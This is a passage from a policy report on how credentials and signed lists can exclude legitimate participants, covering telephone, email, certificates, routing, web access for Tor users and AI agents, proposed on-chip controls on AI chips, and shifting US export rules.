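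The possible penalties are also much harder on a small project. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each affected child if a violation is negligent and up to $7,500 if it is intentional. A negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could therefore cost a project up to $2.5 million. The Act protects providers who make a good-faith effort from liability for a wrong signal, but a project that sends no signal cannot easily rely on that protection. Most volunteer projects have no lawyer to tell them whether the Act covers them.

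To avoid the risk, a small project called MidnightBSD changed its terms in early 2026 to bar California residents from using the system from January 2027. The law is meant to protect children, but the ban applies equally to adults, including those willing to enter their date of birth.

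## Communication protocols that admit or refuse participants

An operating system can stop a program on one device. A communication protocol can cut a person or machine off from everyone else, and it needs no central switch to do so. Each receiver applies a rule of its own, usually of this form:

*accept = (credential valid) AND (issuer on the receiver's list)*

When a receiver requires a credential, senders without an accepted one can no longer reach it. If the receivers that handle 80% of a sender's messages adopt this rule, the sender loses 80% of its reach, even if those receivers never consulted one another. The signed lists proposed for limiting links between AI chips would work the same way. Telephones, email and the web already have such rules, so they show who gets shut out.

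### Signed telephone calls

Fraudsters can make a call appear to come from a bank because the caller's side supplies the number that the recipient sees. US telephone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to counter this. The caller's telephone company signs a short statement containing both numbers, the time and a level of attestation, and sends it with the call. The recipient's company then checks the signature against a certificate from an approved authority.

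| Level | What the signing company vouches for | An honest caller who might get it |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number | A household that got its number from the same company |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not the right to the number | A clinic that got its number from one company and calls through another |
| C (gateway) | Only where the call entered its network | Someone phoning a relative from abroad |

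The level describes what the company knows, not whether the caller is honest. A robocaller who has lawfully rented a number can get an A while the clinic gets a B. The recipient's company may consider the level when deciding whether to block a call or label it as likely spam, so some of the clinic's patients may never pick up.

Some calls arrive without a statement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had to require the system only on internet-based networks, with a deadline of 30 June 2021, according to a 2026 FCC proposal. Older switching equipment drops the statement, so a call that crosses an old exchange arrives unsigned even if the caller's company gave it an A. This mostly affects small and rural carriers, which are slower to replace their exchanges. The FCC gave many small carriers extra time. But since September 2025, a carrier that pays another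 company to sign its calls has needed its own certificate, which it can get only if it is listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database.

Removal from that database is much worse for a provider than a low attestation level. US providers may accept traffic only from listed providers, so a provider that loses its listing is "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network", according to *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025). The other providers do the blocking, so the FCC does not have to touch the removed provider's equipment.

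In December 2024, the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to correct deficient filings or explain why they should stay in the database. The following August, it removed 1,203 of them (Roth Jackson, *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes An Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers*, 2025). The removed providers can file again only with the express approval of two FCC bureaus.

A company with a deficient filing may not have carried illegal calls. Still, these companies had about eight months to respond, and some of those that didn't may have been inactive or had something to hide. Their customers are a clearer case of wrongful exclusion, since a shop with an ordinary phone line has no reason to check its provider's paperwork. Customers may also get little warning. When the FCC (2026) removed 14 more companies on 2 September, it gave all other providers two days to start blocking those companies'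 traffic. The rule also covers resellers and mobile brands that run no network of their own, because the FCC counts them as providers.

### Yahoo and the mailing lists

No regulator can disconnect an email sender like this, but the large mailbox companies can do something similar between them. Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) describes the checks involved. SPF confirms that a message came from one of the mail servers of the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @). DKIM adds the domain's signature to the message. DMARC, which Yahoo, Gmail, Facebook, PayPal and others set up in 2012, compares the results with the address in the From line:

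*pass = (SPF valid AND its domain matches From) OR (DKIM valid AND its domain matches From)*

The domain's owner also publishes an instruction for messages that fail. Receivers can deliver them as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

In April 2014 Yahoo told mailbox companies to reject messages from its users' addresses that failed both the SPF check and the signature check, because spammers were forging those addresses. Suppose Ann, who has a Yahoo address, writes to a gardening mailing list. The list's server sends out her message from its own domain, so SPF no longer matches Yahoo. The server also adds the list's name to the subject line and a footer to the text, which breaks Yahoo's signature. Both checks fail, so every mailbox company that follows Yahoo's instruction rejects Ann's message.

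List software commonly unsubscribes addresses that keep rejecting mail, so Ann's posts could also get a Gmail user removed from the list, even one who had never dealt with Yahoo. Her messages failed the test although nobody had forged anything, because its designers had assumed that mail travels directly from sender to recipient. Mailing lists had been breaking that assumption for decades.

*Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016) documented the problem for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. One of its editors worked at Yahoo. The usual workaround is for the list to put its own address in the From line. The message then passes, but it no longer appears to come from Ann, and a member trying to reply to her privately may write to all 500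 people by mistake.

Later standards have repaired only part of the damage. ARC, an experimental standard from 2019, lets a list sign a record that Ann's message passed the test on arrival. Each mailbox company must still decide whether to trust the list, and it is more likely to know a big hosting firm than a gardening club with its own server. The IETF's drafts for a revised DMARC advise domains whose users post to mailing lists not to ask for rejection. Meanwhile, the pressure to authenticate has grown. Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders, and Gmail's threshold for bulk is about 5,000 messages a day.

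### When the issuer withdraws the credential

Owners of email domains publish their own keys, so no outside authority has to issue them. But website certificates come from certification authorities, which can revoke or refuse to renew them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western certification authorities did both to some sanctioned Russian organisations, including banks. Browsers could then warn customers away from their bank's real website.

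The sanctions were meant to cut off the banks, not their depositors. Most Russian websites were less affected, because Let's Encrypt, a free non-profit certificate authority, kept serving ordinary sites. In March 2022 the Russian government set up its own authority, but the main Western browsers did not accept its certificates, so users had to switch to a Russian browser or install the government's root certificate by hand. Anyone who installed it gave the authority the technical means to vouch for a fake copy of any website.

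The authorities in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which secures the routing of internet traffic, can affect whether traffic arrives at all, whereas a website without a certificate can still be reached. Networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and originally nothing stopped one network from claiming another's block. RPKI adds a hierarchy of certificates. A regional registry certifies the blocks it hands out, the holders certify the parts they pass on, and a signed statement names the network that may announce each block. A router can then class an announcement as valid, invalid or unknown. Many networks drop the invalid ones and accept the rest.

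RPKI's designers assumed that attackers would target the routing and that the authorities would act properly. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) instead examines what would happen if an authority made mistakes, was hacked or was compelled to act. *Impacting IP Address Reachability via RPKI Manipulations* (Cooper, Brogle and colleagues, 2013), a set of slides, shows a real part of the hierarchy. ARIN, the North American registry, sits above the carrier Level 3, which holds a block of about 16.8 million addresses. Level 3 sits above ChinaCache, which has 256 of those addresses.

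Suppose Level 3 has signed a statement covering its whole block, and somebody withdraws the separate statement for ChinaCache's 256 addresses. ChinaCache's announcement then becomes invalid, because Level 3's larger statement covers the same addresses and names a different network. Networks that enforce the rule stop sending traffic to ChinaCache, although nobody has ordered them to block it. Without Level 3's statement, the announcement would become unknown, and routers would still accept it.

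*Impacting IP Prefix Reachability via RPKI Manipulations* (Brogle, Cooper and colleagues, 2013) showed that any party above a block in the hierarchy can do this without affecting neighbouring addresses. An ordinary fault can have the same effect, for instance when the server that publishes the statements is down for too long or one of its files is malformed. These papers describe what an authority could do and are not evidence that one has done it deliberately. However, the power has grown since 2013 because many more networks now enforce the rule.

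Goldberg and Forrest (2014) argue in *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure* that security hierarchies also create a "locus of control", which the authorities near the top can use for many kinds of policy. In *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper and colleagues), some of the same researchers proposed tools that would make withdrawals visible. These tools would at least let ChinaCache tell a fault from a takedown.

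### Tor users and anonymous tokens

Websites can refuse visitors because of others who share their network address, even when no credential is involved. Tor hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, so many people reach a website from the same exit address. Khattak and colleagues (2016), in *Do You See What I See?*, loaded the front pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every Tor exit and found that 3.67% of the sites, about 37, blocked Tor users. Some sites blocked Tor on purpose. Others used automatic filters that blocked everyone sharing an exit after one user's abuse.

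That figure is old, and it is probably low because a site can show its front page to Tor users and still refuse to let them log in. Less is known about obstacles short of refusal, such as CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) could cite only anecdotal evidence that Tor users get more and harder ones.

Privacy Pass lets such visitors show that they have passed a check without revealing who they are. The website names an issuer it trusts. The visitor's software satisfies an attester, for example by solving a CAPTCHA, using an account or attesting to the device. The issuer then signs a token that the software has mathematically disguised, and the software removes the disguise before giving the token to the website. The website can verify the signature, but the issuer cannot recognise the token as one it signed for that visitor.

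The IETF describes the architecture in RFC 9576, which acknowledges two problems. A website could admit only visitors with tokens, which would shut out anyone whose software, hardware or identity provider didn't suit the attester. The document therefore calls diversity in attestation "critically important" for websites that are otherwise open to the public. The second problem is that this diversity can weaken tokens as evidence. If an issuer accepts either a genuine device or a solved CAPTCHA, a token proves no more than whichever is easier to fake.

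The second problem is centralisation. A token hides its holder only among people whose tokens look the same. In a group of two, a website has an even chance of guessing who is visiting, whereas in a group of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) it has almost none. Each additional issuer splits users into smaller groups, so privacy is stronger with only a few issuers, but those few then decide who gets in. Adding issuers to reduce their control would weaken the anonymity that the system was built to provide.

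Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, is working on tokens of this kind with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Mozilla has promoted the project, called PACT, as an alternative to attesting to software. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that PACT should also admit authorised AI agents. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning that once such infrastructure exists, "what gets proven can expand", perhaps to having a Google account.

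### How often websites refuse AI agents

AI agents that read web pages for their users run into defences built against scrapers and spam. Slides from Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) describe agents as "guilty by association", because much anti-abuse work goes into detecting automation of any kind. Parvez's *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (2026) distinguishes websites that block agents deliberately from those that mistake them for scrapers.

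The best measurements come from Chen, Chen and Karray's *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). In October 2026 they used the same client to request pages from 4,705 popular websites under 15 declared names, changing only the name, and compared the replies with those it received when identified as Chrome.

| Declared name | What it is | Websites that refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | An ordinary browser | 0.5% |
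| Unknown research bot | A name linked to no company | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's agent fetching a page for a user | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's equivalent | 21.2% |
| python-requests | A common programming tool | 23.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's collector of training data | 27.8% |

Some of these refusals were correct, because the researchers were not OpenAI or Anthropic and their requests only claimed to come from agents such as "ChatGPT-User". The researchers then had Anthropic's own fetcher, which uses an address range that Anthropic publishes, request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The fetcher received 77% of the pages. Websites blocked it from only 2%, and it declined to read another 14%.

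Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring oneself is easy for companies that own address ranges and hard for everyone else. In their data, however, the outcome for small developers seems to depend on the name they give an agent. An agent with a new name resembles the unknown bot, which few websites refused, but one that keeps the default name of a standard tool may lose access to nearly a quarter of popular sites. Refusals also varied with the company protecting the site. Sites behind Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, refused the unknown bot 32% of the time, compared with 0.9% for sites behind Cloudflare. Together the two companies serve 49% of the websites but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI names.

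A developer whose agent is refused may struggle to find out why. Website operators can state which bots they want to exclude in a public file, robots.txt, but 88% of the refusals of agents that fetch pages for users came from sites whose file did not exclude them. When the same client identified itself as Chrome, 61% of the refusals it had received under AI names disappeared. Some developers have evidently noticed this, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 6 of 30 agents presented themselves much like Chrome.

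### Who would vouch for an agent

At present, an agent proves its identity mainly by using a published internet address. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the index published a stable name and address range. Dedicated ranges are expensive, and small developers usually rent cloud servers whose addresses change. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that a bot that changes address loses its reputation. The operator of a wrongly blocked client also has little recourse, because nobody explains why the client was blocked or what to do about it.

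Web Bot Auth, which the IETF is developing, would identify an automated agent by a signature instead of its IP address. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The agent's developer publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs each request and includes that web address. The website then fetches the key, checks the signature and stores the web address as the agent's identity. The signature should expire within 24 hours.

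Nobody issues this identity, and the draft gives no authority a way to revoke it. A student can get one for the price of a domain name or less, and keep it when changing cloud providers. If the developer's key server fails, websites must keep the copy of the key they already hold, so that an outage doesn't cut the agent off from every site at once. Meunier and Major also write that a missing signature is not evidence against the sender. In theory, this design avoids most of the problems of the phone database and RPKI.

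But a valid signature proves only who sent a request, and each website still decides whom to admit. Most will probably leave that decision to the company that protects them, just as services let Google decide which phones to approve. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a class of "signed agents" that sign their requests and comply with Cloudflare's policy. According to Agent Community, which promotes its own verification scheme, operators have to apply, satisfy the policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare delists them if they become inactive. A new agent could then be unable to reach that minimum because it needs approval to get traffic.

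Participants raised this worry at an IETF meeting in Montréal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor feared that the whole effect might be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to manage and wanted the group to concentrate on independent developers with few resources. Earlier in the meeting, Thibault Meunier had said that fair access for bots was one of the aims. John Levine compared the problem to spam, where sender reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades of development.

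The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* group rules out assigning reputations to bots but requires the group to address effects on the openness of the web. The group planned to submit the authentication standard for approval in April 2026, but it was still a draft in September.

Rival proposals would control access at a different point. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites check agents' signatures against a registry of operators, so each agent would need a registered operator. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, would have organisations called anchors vet each bot and issue it an anonymous credential. A website could see which anchor had approved a bot and limit how many requests each bot made, but it could not use the credential to identify a bot or single it out.

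| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | Where a small developer could be refused |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Nobody; the developer publishes a key | At each website |
| Cloudflare's signed agents | Cloudflare | At Cloudflare, and then at websites that rely on its list |
| Agent-First registry | The registry of operators | At registration |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | An anchor | At the anchor, or at websites that reject that anchor |

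Anonymity would protect a bot from a website operator who dislikes it, which Web Bot Auth cannot do. But the bot's access would then depend on the anchor's conditions. Rescorla and Barnes mention a $100 payment or proof of a company's existence as possible conditions. The payment would be a small obstacle for most developers, but requiring a company would shut out every hobbyist who has not formed one. Rescorla and Barnes also suggest that a large network such as Cloudflare's could act as an anchor, in which case it could refuse a bot for all its customers at once. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

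Few agents sign their requests for now, and ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 in the index that did. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. A website that blocks a large agent because of one user's abuse also blocks all the agent's other users, as happens with Tor. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial solution, a scrambled user number that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent.

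Some legitimate bots are useful only if websites don't recognise them as bots. At the Montréal meeting, Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot identifies itself, the shop can show it different prices. Anonymous credentials don't solve this, because they still mark the visitor as a bot. Under Web Bot Auth, the bot could leave its requests unsigned, but that would work only while shops still admitted unsigned visitors.

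## Who controls the keys, lists and updates

An AI chip with a built-in control could depend on a list that somebody else keeps, as network access often does. The rule the chip enforces could then change every week, even though its circuits would stay the same for years.

### A fixed circuit and a changing rule

Suppose a chip runs only in approved regions and reads a signed list to find out which those are:

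*run = (list signed by the authority) AND (list is the newest version) AND (region on the list)*

The circuit runs this check the same way whatever the list contains. If version 7 includes Malaysia and version 8 leaves it out, a chip in Kuala Lumpur stops working when version 8 takes effect, although its owner has done nothing differently. The version check prevents owners from going back to version 7, even if version 8 contains a mistake.

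An owner might not install version 8. The security module that CNAS proposes would prevent this, because users would have "no choice but to update" when the old firmware had a flaw. CNAS proposes forced updates for security patches, but they would work equally well for new rules. CNAS also notes that governments need not use the features as soon as chips have them, so a buyer might accept the mechanism years before learning what it will enforce.

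Control over such a chip consists of four powers, which different parties hold today:

| Power | Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Cloud provider | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing keys | Certifies each chip's key and holds the key that signs firmware | Issues customers' logins | None yet; a licensing authority would hold the key that signs operating licences |
| Defining what is approved | Publishes the measurements that genuine firmware should produce | Chooses its customers and sets terms of use | Decides which buyers may receive chips |
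| Revoking | Can withdraw a chip's certificate, so that it fails attestation | Can close an account | Can cancel an export licence, which stops shipments but not delivered chips |
| Updating firmware | Writes and signs updates | Installs them on the chips it rents out | Has to act through the designer |

At present the government controls the legal list of who may own the chips but cannot access them, whereas the designer can do so through firmware. Cloud customers are more exposed to being cut off. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud providers already meter usage and could in principle revoke access in real time. Many customers would then have to look abroad for another provider, since only 30 countries had public cloud sites with GPUs in a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

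An operating licence would put a chip's owner in much the same position as a cloud customer. CNAS leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence. A regulator might at least have to give reasons for refusing and hear appeals, while a manufacturer could also refuse for commercial reasons.

### How the US export lists moved

US export rules show how often such a list might change. These legal lists govern shipments, and no chip enforces them. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that administers them, changed course four times in 22 months.

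| Date | Change | Who gained access | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three tiers of countries, with limits for most of the world | Small buyers in some countries that already needed licences | Large buyers in countries with no earlier limits, once compliance began |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the tiers | The countries newly limited in January | Nobody directly |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Approved buyers in China and Macau | Nobody directly |
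| November 2026 | New licences for data centres that serve certain foreign companies, and for five more countries | Formerly limited countries, but only on paper | Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, and many buyers in the five countries |

#### The tiers of January 2025

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the tiers as a small group of close allies with almost no restrictions, a group of arms-embargoed countries that were already barred, and a large group in between. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga counts 18 countries in the first group. That group excluded Poland, Iceland and Colombia, although they had faced no AI chip restrictions before.

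The middle countries each received an allocation of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing speed. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company that passed a security review would get its own allocation, which would not count against its country's. Small orders needed no licence. Burga puts the limit at about 1,700 H100 chips per firm per year, then worth $42.5 million.

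Some of the exceptions took effect at once, but companies had 120 days to comply with the restrictions. Shortly before that period ended, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so Poland's new limits were never applied. But Yang and Shah (2026), in *BIS’s New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips*, warned exporters in February 2026 that the rule was still in effect, and BIS formally rescinded most of it only that November.

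#### The H200 rule and Beijing's own list

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption of refusal for H200 exports to China. Sellers could now apply if an independent American laboratory tested the chips, the buyer screened its own users, and shipments to China and Macau stayed below half of those to US customers. The presumption of refusal remained for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, such as a Shanghai company's data centre in Singapore.

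Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but the companies also needed Beijing's permission. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. By then, Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China, and its interim chief executive did not explain why.

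#### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule concerns companies that rent chips in third countries instead of importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Burga equates 26.9 million TPP with 1,700 H100s, which puts the threshold at about 760 H100s.

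The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips. Qualifying buyers with a parent company in the United States are exempt. A supplier may therefore need a licence to sell to a Malaysian university but not to an American firm's data centre next door, even if both buyers are equally honest.

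The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and the public has 60 days from then to comment. An agency can publish a list without deciding what goes on it. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### What would change if chips enforced the lists

Suppose the weather laboratory from the earlier examples is in Kuala Lumpur and bought its 64 chips in the summer of 2025, when BIS was not enforcing the tiers. The November rule covers exports and transfers, so the laboratory can keep using these chips, though its next order will generally need a licence. If the chips enforced the list, all 64 would stop working at the next update unless the authority had added an exemption for earlier purchases. To apply that exemption, the authority would need a reliable record of when each chip was sold.

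Legal rules often contain such allowances. The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027, and has a separate 30-day provision for some shipments already on their way. Officials can also decline to enforce a rule they regard as a mistake, as BIS did with the tiers for 18 months. Chips that held the tier list would have kept applying it despite a press release, until somebody signed a replacement and the chips' owners installed it.

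A chip also could not apply much of the November rule, which depends on what a seller knew, where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters and whether several data centres work as one. A person would have to settle these questions and then grant or withhold a licence. The chip would only enforce the decision immediately, so an owner could appeal only after the machines were off.

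This speed is the main attraction for the regulator. Tang and Tran think the H200 conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies. Operating licences would let Washington stop the chips from working even after delivery if it changed its mind about the H200. That power would give Beijing another reason to keep the chips out.

### Two disputed service cut-offs

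Companies have already turned governments' lists into cut-offs for customers who depended on their services. Both cases below involve Microsoft and ordinary office software.

#### Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in western India. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara to reduce Russia's oil income. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the service and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to withdraw it.

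Microsoft restored the accounts on 30 July, before the court ruled. It said that it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service with the EU, but gave no detailed public reason for the suspension. On the day the EU announced the sanctions, India's foreign ministry had said that India does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions.

The EU sanctioned Nayara deliberately, but its list stayed the same while Nayara lost and regained its Microsoft email within eight days. Microsoft changed either its reading of its obligations or its willingness to take a legal risk. A company in that position has good reason to be cautious, since it may be penalized for serving a sanctioned customer and usually loses little by refusing one.

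#### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and applied them to the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft denied that it had suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements are compatible, because closing one account does not suspend service to a whole organisation. They leave unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account, and how much choice the court had. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, Microsoft said it had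 left their accounts open.

The US government defended the sanctions as a response to illegitimate actions against America and Israel. The day after Trump's order, 79 of the court's member states issued a joint statement supporting the court. In April, before the email dispute became public, Microsoft had promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise would not help a customer whom Microsoft cut off out of caution, without a government order.

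Both customers could switch providers. Nayara used the Indian email provider Rediff during the suspension, and in October 2025 the court was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Russian banks that lost their website certificates had more difficulty because browsers did not accept the Russian replacements. The owner of a chip that accepts licences from only one key would have no alternative provider.

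### Function creep and concentrated power

Function creep is the extension of a rule or technology beyond its original purpose. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra gives the example of facial recognition, which police may acquire to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. Vipra expects a similar danger with chips. If a government can monitor and shut down dangerous computing, it can do the same to computing it merely finds inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with its favourites.

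Vipra's second concern is that a single government would decide for everyone. Nearly all advanced AI chips use American technology, so the United States could make built-in controls a condition of export. Supporters reply that countries could use the same controls to verify one another's promises. But other countries could not be sure that the United States was not also making chips without the controls, or keeping a hidden way to bypass them. Publishing the design, as Petrie and colleagues propose for FlexHEG, would make a hidden bypass easier to find but could not rule out a separate supply of unrestricted chips.

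Countries that distrust the controls would then invest in their own chips. Vipra concludes that the controls could fail at their original purpose and still give governments and companies more power over everyone who still used chips that have them.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, supports hardware controls but shares much of this concern. He warns that officials could use them to suppress commercial competitors or to deny computing power for political reasons. Without local institutions, he writes, poorer countries would get verification systems that they "can use but cannot govern". He proposes that regional bodies, perhaps under the African Union or ASEAN, do the checking and handle disputes. According to Gomes, the researcher Lennart Heim said in 2024 that a remote off-switch could significantly deter even allies from using controlled chips.

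Vipra's argument rests on analogy, but the legal lists provide some more direct evidence. BIS justified the H200 rule on national security grounds, but its conditions also protect American customers' place in the queue, and the chips were subject to a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States. In August 2025 the government had allowed sales of weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, an arrangement that Gomes calls legally contested. Export controls had become a source of government income. CNAS itself suggests that limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards may be useful if the government later controls exports of those cards.

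However, the government has also loosened restrictions. It dropped the tiers before they applied and relaxed the H200 rule in China's favour. This record is better evidence that such rules change quickly than that they always expand.

The evidence on the last step of Vipra's argument is mixed. Tang and Tran report that Beijing has in some cases tied approval for foreign chips to purchases of Chinese ones, and they see no sign that H200 sales have slowed its push for independence. They also think each added layer of monitoring gives a country more reason to rely on its own computing. Beijing's complaints about alleged back doors in the H20 fit that view. But China was building its own chips before any American chip had an off-switch, so built-in controls could at most speed up a process already under way.

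### How built-in checks could widen access

The case for built-in checks starts from the harm of blanket restrictions, which officials may impose on a whole country when they can't tell honest buyers from smugglers. Suppose that 100 firms in one country want chips and five of them would send the chips on to China. A ban stops all five but also denies chips to 95 honest firms. If a built-in check caught four of the five smugglers and wrongly failed two of the honest firms, the government could lift the ban. The other 93 honest firms could then buy chips, though one smuggler could too.

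CNAS expects on-chip enforcement to reduce the need for broad export controls and to allow rules aimed at particular users or uses. To persuade chip companies to do the research, it recommends that the Commerce Department promise them market access if their products have specified security features. The government could, for instance, agree not to extend controls to new countries, or stop refusing export licenses by default for lower-risk customers in China.

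Burga proposes a more detailed version but rules out easier access for China and Russia, because states could probably defeat the security features. BIS would certify chip models that resist tampering and have a way either to confirm that a chip has not moved to a forbidden country or to make it much less useful for forbidden work. A firm in a higher-risk country could buy up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence if the chips were certified, but only 200 if they were not.

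The limit at the time was 1,700 chips a year, certified or not. As drafted, the proposal gives nobody more access than before, and buyers of uncertified chips could lose up to 1,500 a year. Burga acknowledges this and calls it an advantage, since the government would lose nothing if the security features failed. He adds that other versions could relax the rules overall. Whether his own version widens access depends on what BIS would otherwise have done. If it was going to cut everyone's limit to 200, honest buyers could avoid that cut by buying certified chips.

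Burga's argument also has a precedent. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from its usual export restrictions if the sender encrypted the data to a high standard, and all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet it. In that case, a technical safeguard replaced a restriction. But encrypting data doesn't let anyone turn off the customer's computer later, so the precedent is weak evidence of whether buyers would accept a mechanism that does.

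### What evidence would decide between them

If the advocates of conditional access are right, governments should relax their rules as checks become available. The H200 rule widened access, but its conditions were laboratory tests, customer screening and a sales cap, none of which needed a new feature in the chip. The November rule counts slightly against the advocates' view. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could by then report where many chips were, yet the exemption that Morrison Foerster describes for the five countries depends on where the buyer's parent company is based, not on whether anyone can verify the chips. One rule written in haste is weak evidence, and BIS may revise it after the comment period. A better test would compare licence decisions for similar buyers in the same country, some with verifiable chips and some without. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could provide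 the data if Congress passes the act and BIS publishes its decisions.

It would be stronger evidence against Vipra's fear if the government promised in writing that verified buyers in Malaysia could buy chips without a licence for five years, and kept the promise through a trade dispute. If it still required licences from verified buyers, the fear would look more pressing.

If an authority published every refusal and revocation, along with its purpose, outsiders could detect function creep by counting how many concerned smuggling and how many concerned tariffs, unpaid fees or political disputes. They could also see whether each new use required a new law or only an updated list.

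Heim's concern is the easiest to test because it is about what customers choose. A manufacturer could offer buyers in allied countries the same chip with and without an off-switch and see how large a discount they wanted for the one with the switch.

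## Design rules that limit wrongful exclusion

The people who control a chip's keys and lists can promise to use them fairly, but owners then depend on them to keep the promise. Protections can also go into the design of the control or the law behind it. Designers can limit which machines a rule covers, accept more than one kind of proof, make the consequences of a failed check less severe, require several parties to sign a decision, and let owners challenge it. The main drawback is that each protection also helps some of the people the rule targets.

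### Published principles

The Trusted Computing Group, the alliance behind the TPM security chip, wrote its own principles during the dispute over trusted computing. *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)* lists aims such as preserving privacy and owner control, interoperability, and portability of users' data. Under these principles, it is also inappropriate to coerce people into using the chip.

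These aims are hard to apply. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) pointed out that a promise to avoid "artificial" barriers to interoperability is weak when nobody agrees which barriers are artificial. The EFF's Seth Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, objected that a draft did not say which uses were appropriate, and he expected coercion to happen. The alliance also only wrote the specifications and had no power over the companies that would use its chip. It could not stop a bank from turning away customers whose PCs would not attest, though this might violate the principle against coercion. Another commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society still praised the final document as probably the best the members could agree on.

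The German government was more specific in a 2012 position paper on trusted computing and secure boot. It wanted owners to have full control of these features, and manufacturers to ship devices with them switched off. It also wanted owners to be able to switch them off again later without harming software that did not use them. Anyone could test a device against these demands. Windows tablets with ARM processors would have failed, because their owners could not turn secure boot off. But the paper was only a statement of policy, and manufacturers had no duty to follow it.

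### Owner override

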